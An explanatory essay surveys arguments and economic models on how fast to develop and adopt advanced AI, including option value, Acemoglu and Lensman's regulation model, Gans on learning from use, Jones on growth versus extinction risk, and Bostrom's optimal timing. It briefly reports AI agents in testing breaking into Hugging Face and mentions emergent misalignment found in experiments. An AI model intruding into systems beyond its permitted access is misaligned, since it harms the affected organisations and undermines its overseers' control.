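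Narayanan and Kapoor reject expected-loss calculations for AI catastrophes. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck, but nobody has a comparable record or model for an AI catastrophe. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of restrictions are just as uncertain, and some could make matters worse. If they are right, p in the formula B − pD is unknown, so the formula can't be used to justify either speeding up or slowing down.

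Some people describe catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero. They compare it to the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until better measurements resolved the question. Calling a risk speculative should not by itself reassure anyone, since people would have been right to prepare for the asteroid if better measurements had been impossible.

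Narayanan and Kapoor respond to this uncertainty by preferring policies that help whichever forecast is right. They draw on Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who divide approaches to governing new technology into risk analysis and precaution, which come before the harm, and liability and resilience, which deal mainly with harm once it happens. Resilience still requires preparation. Against biological attacks, for example, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to confine powerful AI to a few organisations. They argue that such a policy would concentrate power and would fail badly if one company's model leaked or its safeguards broke.

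Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), allows precaution but requires stronger justification for it, and stronger still when a restriction falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm or when a government bypasses its normal procedures. Limits on nuclear weapons are at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium or similar material, which is hard to make. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no such bottleneck and that restrictions would gain a few months at most. They also note that the American government tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s, before such software became the basis of online banking. They admit that resilience has a poor record too, because it requires many public bodies to spend money and cooperate, and the American federal government has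 done little of either.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply on an online forum, argues that slow adoption shows how institutions behave but reveals little about the technology they adopt. It also objects that reasoning from past technologies, taken to its limit, would rule out any change bigger than earlier ones. Both points are sound, but they show only that AI could be exceptional. The reply accepts that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right anyway.

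One of their assumptions now looks weaker. In 2025 they wrote that risks come mainly from putting AI to use, not from developing it, and that organisations would give a system important work only after it had proved reliable at less important work. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Hugging Face did detect the attack before OpenAI did, which is consistent with the case for resilience. That case would be weaker for an attack that did irreversible damage within hours.

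### The doomed climber

All these writers assume that making a technology safer is at least not harmful. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, question even that. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, only let her climb higher first, so a friend who wants to limit her injuries should refuse. The version for AI has four premises:

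1. A safety failure will certainly happen, where a failure means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that people should not make AI safer. They treat it as a puzzle, since most readers will want to reject the conclusion, and ask which premise to give up. They do not extend the argument to sterilising surgical instruments or locking doors, which do not make scalpels or burglars more dangerous over time.

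Against optimists who deny that failure is certain, Cappelen and colleagues argue that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability, and that safety, unlike destruction, requires precision. They compare safety to darts, where hitting the inner tenth of a target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target at all. But a limit on reliability makes failure certain only in the very long run, so, as with Yampolskiy's argument, much depends on how low engineers can get the yearly risk. Precision is also not always so hard to achieve. The fatal accident rate of airliners has fallen several hundredfold since 1959, while the largest airliners have grown less than tenfold.

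Others accept that the first failure will be worse but consider the total harm. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first attack 15 times as deadly but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. They reply that real cases are less clear, because an early disaster might prompt people to prevent later ones, and a technology that seems safe may attract investment that brings the final disaster sooner.

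This reply weakens Cappelen and colleagues' own position. If an early disaster makes people stop or change course, then people can learn from failure, which Cappelen and colleagues elsewhere doubt they can do well enough. If it does not, preventing the early disaster simply saves lives. The argument works best if a small disaster would make people stop but no lesser warning would. That is possible, but far more specific than the four premises suggest.

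A third group of measures would reduce the damage a failure does. Cappelen and colleagues warn that such measures might spread out the timing of failures, which is harmful if damage grows steeply over time. If damage grows with the square of time, for example, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while one equally likely in year 5 or year 15 does (25 + 225)/2 = 125 on average. But if the measure also halved the damage, the average would fall to about 63. They concede a similar point in their example of handles fixed to the rock, which help a climber go higher but also let her catch herself as she falls.

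The third premise describes something that does happen. The American geographer Gilbert White observed in the 1940s that levees encourage people to build on flood plains. The levees hold back small floods, so more houses are in the way when a large one comes over the top. Few engineers conclude that towns should have no levees. Planners can limit building behind them, just as the climber's friend could ask her to come down. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research as a possible implication, but in their argument they compare only climbing with chalk and climbing without it. The third premise would be false if developers used better safety methods to make existing systems safer and did not build more powerful ones sooner as a result.

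## Economic models of how fast to adopt a transformative technology

Economists have tried to calculate how fast a society should adopt a technology that might prove dangerous. Their answers range from waiting for decades to going ahead almost at once. The mathematics is fairly simple, so the answers differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about learning, irreversibility and the value of life.

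### The value of keeping a choice open

The basic idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers land that people can develop now or later but cannot restore afterwards.

Suppose a government can drain a marsh for farmland now or in ten years. Draining it now brings a gain of 10 over the first decade. After that, the farmland is equally likely to bring a further 40 or to cost 30, because the marsh may turn out to have protected a town from floods. Research during the first decade will show which. The average results are:

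Drain now: 10 + (0.5 × 40) − (0.5 × 30) = 15

Wait, then decide without the research: (0.5 × 40) − (0.5 × 30) = 5

Wait, then decide with the research: (0.5 × 40) + (0.5 × 0) = 20

A government that overlooks the research values waiting at 5 and draining the marsh at 15, so it drains the marsh, but taking the research into account raises the value of waiting to 20 and makes waiting the better choice. The difference between 20 and 5 is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It does not depend on risk aversion, since all three figures are plain averages.

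Waiting has this value only if people are uncertain, expect to learn more and cannot undo the choice. If they could restore the marsh at no cost, draining it now would be worth 10 + 20 = 30 and would be the best option. An irreversible choice can still be right. If the first decade's farming brought 20 instead of 10, draining now would be worth 25, more than waiting.

Sometimes people can learn about a project only by starting it, as the economist A. Myrick Freeman pointed out in 1984. An oil company, for example, has to drill a well to find out whether a site off California holds enough oil. If draining a tenth of the marsh were the only way to learn about the floods, doing that first would be worth

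1 + (0.5 × 40) − (0.5 × 3) = 19.5

which beats both draining everything and waiting without information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accept this point but think it seldom applies to environmental harm. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. Where people do have to learn by developing, they add, the right amount of development depends on how much of it the lesson requires.

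Economists later applied similar reasoning to business investment. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) examines how the two theories are related.

### Waiting for a disaster that may never come

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each of its many sectors can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses in many sectors at once (a "disaster"). Sectors would then want to return to the old technology, but some would be unable to.

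People in the model learn about the risk of a disaster just by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability that a disaster is coming and assume that, if so, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%.

Before any disaster, a sector should use the new technology if

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

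where

- Qₒ and Qₙ are the quality of the old and new technologies, which grow at the rates gₒ and gₙ;
- α is how well the new technology suits the sector, so αQₙ is the sector's output with it;
- δQₙ is the yearly damage the sector does after a disaster if it still uses the new technology;
- μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is its yearly rate of arrival if it is;
- η is the chance that a sector using the new technology cannot switch back;
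- ρ is the discount rate, by which people value next year's output less than this year's.

The left side is what the sector gains this year by using the new technology. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and traps the sector, multiplied by what the sector would then lose. That loss includes all the future output of the old technology, plus the amount by which the new technology's future damage exceeds its future output.

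Faster growth in the new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because it raises the present value of future damage. At a discount rate ρ, a yearly loss that starts at 1 and grows at the rate gₙ has a present value of 1/(ρ − gₙ). With a discount rate of 4%, that is about 71 if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and 500 if it grows at 3.8%. The future damage from a trapped sector, in excess of its output, therefore counts seven times as much at the higher growth rate. For any given quality, the lost output of the old technology and this year's gain are the same at both rates.

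Acemoglu and Lensman work through both growth rates. They assume that the old technology grows at 2%, that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and that half the sectors would be trapped. Their formula gives the following shares of sectors using the new technology:

| Year | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
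| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Adoption of the faster-growing technology is ahead at first because the technology soon becomes much better than the old one. After about 22 years, the fear of being trapped outweighs this advantage, and adoption falls behind.

Multiplying benefit and damage by the same factor matters here because the alternative to adopting is waiting. Waiting a year forgoes only that year's gain, while a sector that cannot abandon the technology suffers the damage in every later year. The same multiplication would not change a now-or-never choice.

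The paper's appendices show that the result depends on two assumptions about damage. Faster growth calls for faster adoption if a sector's output after a disaster would still exceed the damage it does, or if the damage stays fixed as the technology becomes more productive. Acemoglu and Lensman's example of rising damage is disinformation, which does more harm when the AI that writes it is more capable. That seems reasonable, but a leak from a chemical plant would not necessarily poison twice as many people if the plant produced twice as much per worker.

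The new technology in the model improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. A sector that adopts in year 40 gets the same quality as one that adopted in year 20, so it loses only the gains from the years between. Many real technologies, such as airliners, have improved largely through use, and delaying the adoption of such a technology would sacrifice more benefits than the model predicts.

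The length of the delay also depends heavily on how soon a disaster would appear. If it took 200 years on average instead of 20, and nothing else changed, the slower-growing technology would have spread to 70% of sectors by year 20 rather than 3%. People would learn much more slowly from years without a disaster, but a disaster would also be far less likely in any given year, and that effect matters more in this model.

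Private companies would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A social media company, for example, may profit from disinformation that harms a democracy. A government could correct this by taxing each sector an amount equal to the expected damage its companies ignore, but it would have to know the damage in each sector. A cruder rule would keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some rule of this kind is better than no regulation, provided that companies in every sector bear less than the full damage.

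### Learning about harm from use

People may be able to learn about the harms of AI only by using it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, builds a two-period model on this assumption. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so full adoption is certain to reveal the harm.

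Suppose, for example, that full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 30. The chance that it is harmful is 35%. If nobody could learn anything, adoption would be worth 10 − (0.35 × 30) = −0.5 per period, and people should stay away. If they can learn from use, the average total over both periods, without discounting, is:

| Adoption in the first period | People can stop if harm appears | People cannot stop |
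|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 2.75 | 1 |
| Full | 6 | −1 |

When people can stop, full adoption is best. They lose 0.5 on average in the first period, but there is a 65% chance that the technology turns out to be safe and brings 10 in the second. In general, with benefit b, damage d and no discounting, full adoption is worthwhile if

probability of harm < 2b/(b + d)

which is 50% here. Without learning, the limit would be b/d, or 33%. (The January 2024 draft of the paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the step before it gives a plus.)

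When adoption cannot be reversed, adopting in half the economy is better than adopting everywhere or nowhere. Optimists should also adopt partially. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 30% would adopt everywhere if nobody could learn, but should start with a little under 60% of the economy when people can learn from use. The chance to learn from irreversible use therefore makes optimists adopt more slowly and can make mild pessimists adopt faster. If people learn without using the technology, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, learning can only slow adoption or leave it unchanged.

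Gans calls this alternative lab learning. He suggests that it works well for medicines and building materials because they behave much the same in a test as in use. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A test of an AI tutor may show that students stop doing their own homework but miss the better ways of studying that they develop over several years.

People have discovered some risks of AI in the laboratory and others after release. Researchers found emergent misalignment in experiments, while Waymo found out on public roads that its taxis were passing stopped school buses. The Hugging Face intrusion fits neither category neatly, because the test itself caused the harm. A government that delays release to learn in the laboratory therefore has to make sure the laboratory is secure.

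Gans's assumption that full adoption soon reveals any harm is also optimistic. CFCs were used in refrigerators for more than 40 years before anyone suspected that they damaged the ozone layer. When harm takes that long to appear, wide use adds to the damage while people learn little about it.

### How much risk growth is worth

Neither of these models includes human extinction, from which nobody could learn. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a proportion g and carries a probability r of ending humanity. People choose how many years to use it, after which consumption stays constant.

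Jones measures the value of a year of life, v, in multiples of a year's consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and studies of how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, so v is about 6. Another year of AI adds g to every future year's consumption but brings a chance r of losing all those years. People should therefore continue as long as

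r × v < g

Jones sets g at 10%, five times the usual American growth rate. If r is 1%, r × v is 6%, which is below g, so people should continue. If r is 2%, r × v is 12%, which is above g, so they should never start. Jones says he made up both values of r.

As people grow richer, v rises, because an extra dollar means less to them while staying alive means more. With r at 1%, they should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe it with a number, γ:

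| γ | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, without limit, and a one-in-three risk of extinction is worth taking. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, which is 7 on a scale where death is 0 and present American life is 6. Nobody with these preferences should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction, however rich the survivors would be.

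People with the same γ can still disagree about how fast to adopt the technology if their incomes differ. Extra consumption benefits someone very poor more than someone already comfortable, so the poorer person has more reason to gamble, even though both face the same risk of extinction.

Longer lives change the answer because their value is not subject to this ceiling. An extra year of life is the same kind of thing as the years people would lose in a catastrophe. Jones finds that if AI also reduces deaths from other causes, large existential risks can become acceptable, even to people who give considerable weight to the future.

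The simplest model also assumes that consumption stays flat if nobody uses AI, which makes AI look better than it would if the economy were growing anyway. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) adds ordinary growth and the possibility that a pause makes AI safer. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his calculations, and the new version recommends a pause in some cases.

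### Counting the deaths during a delay

Nick Bostrom earlier urged delay until people knew how to control a superintelligence. His argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) centres on longer life, and he compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that went well could cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

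He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If everyone instead kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching a superintelligence with a probability x of killing everyone therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

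This compares launching now with never launching. People could also wait while researchers reduce the risk, although some would die in the meantime. If m is the yearly death rate before the launch, n the rate after a successful one, x the current risk and s the rate at which research reduces it, Bostrom's assumptions imply that people should wait as long as

s × x > m × (1 − x) − n

The left side is how much the risk falls in a year. The right side is roughly the chance that someone dies that year and misses a launch that would have succeeded. Bostrom's figures for m and n are 2.5% and 0.07%. The table gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile, together with the waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

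| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |

Slow safety research is a reason to launch at a higher risk, because waiting reduces the risk so slowly. The waits become much longer if people value the distant future less. With a 3% discount rate, a starting risk of 80% that falls by 1% a year justifies waiting 76 years instead of 14. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the wait drops to 27 years.

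Bostrom expects research to speed up once people have the actual system to study, so he favours developing it quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one version, researchers test the system during the pause and launch early if it keeps passing or late if it keeps failing. Testing again provides option value, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as development moving to secret military programmes or a temporary ban becoming permanent.

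Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5% a year makes short delays look more harmful than they are. It gives people an average of 40 more years of life, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. With the lower rate, the 19% in the table falls to about 6%, and a starting risk of 20% justifies waiting roughly ten years instead of eight months. People who think the risk is high and falling steadily could accept nearly all his other assumptions and still favour a long delay.

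He also grants that an effective treatment for ageing, developed without superintelligence, could justify waiting as long as 50 years. His case for haste depends heavily on how likely such a treatment is, but he does not estimate that likelihood.

The most basic objection to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it considers only people alive today, so extinction counts as no worse than their deaths. Anyone who also cares about future generations will think extinction far worse and will accept a longer delay to make it less likely. Bostrom presents this limit as deliberate, and a note at the start of the online version says that other important factors would affect the best date overall. In the paper's online discussion, a reply that appears to be his says he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered.

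In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom argues that people who are older, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch. But that depends on how likely they think the launch is to kill them, and Häggström evidently thinks the danger is great.

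### What decides between haste and delay

The models disagree mainly because they answer these questions differently:

| Question | Favours haste | Favours delay | What people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do people discover harm? | By using the technology | By research, or just by waiting | Both happen, and some harms take decades to appear |
| Can they stop? | Yes, cheaply | No | Cruise withdrew its cars within days, but CFCs stay in the air for about a century |
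| How does damage grow? | It stays fixed or below the benefit | It exceeds the benefit and rises with productivity | It varies by technology, and nobody has measured it for advanced AI |
| How fast does extra wealth lose its value? | Slowly | Quickly | Economists have estimates of γ but disagree about them |
| Would success greatly lengthen lives? | Yes | No, or other medicine would do it anyway | The number of deaths is known, but a cure for ageing is speculative |
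| Does waiting reduce the risk? | Very little, or so fast that a short wait is enough | Steadily, from a high starting point | Nobody has a reliable measure of either the risk or its rate of decline |
| Who counts? | People alive now | Future generations too | This is a moral question that data cannot settle |

The figures that economists know best, such as death rates and the value of a year of life, are not enough to determine how fast to adopt AI without less certain figures, such as the yearly existential risk. In Jones's model, raising that risk from 1% to 2% cuts the optimal period of AI use from 40 years to zero, and nobody can yet measure the risk accurately enough to distinguish 1% from 2%.

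Reversibility is easier to investigate, and people have some control over it. A hospital that starts using an AI system can keep its old equipment, train staff to work without the system, and practise switching back. In Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, this lowers η, the chance of being trapped. If η fell to zero, the right side of the condition would vanish, and each sector could adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. But this preparation would not help if a disaster left nobody to switch back.
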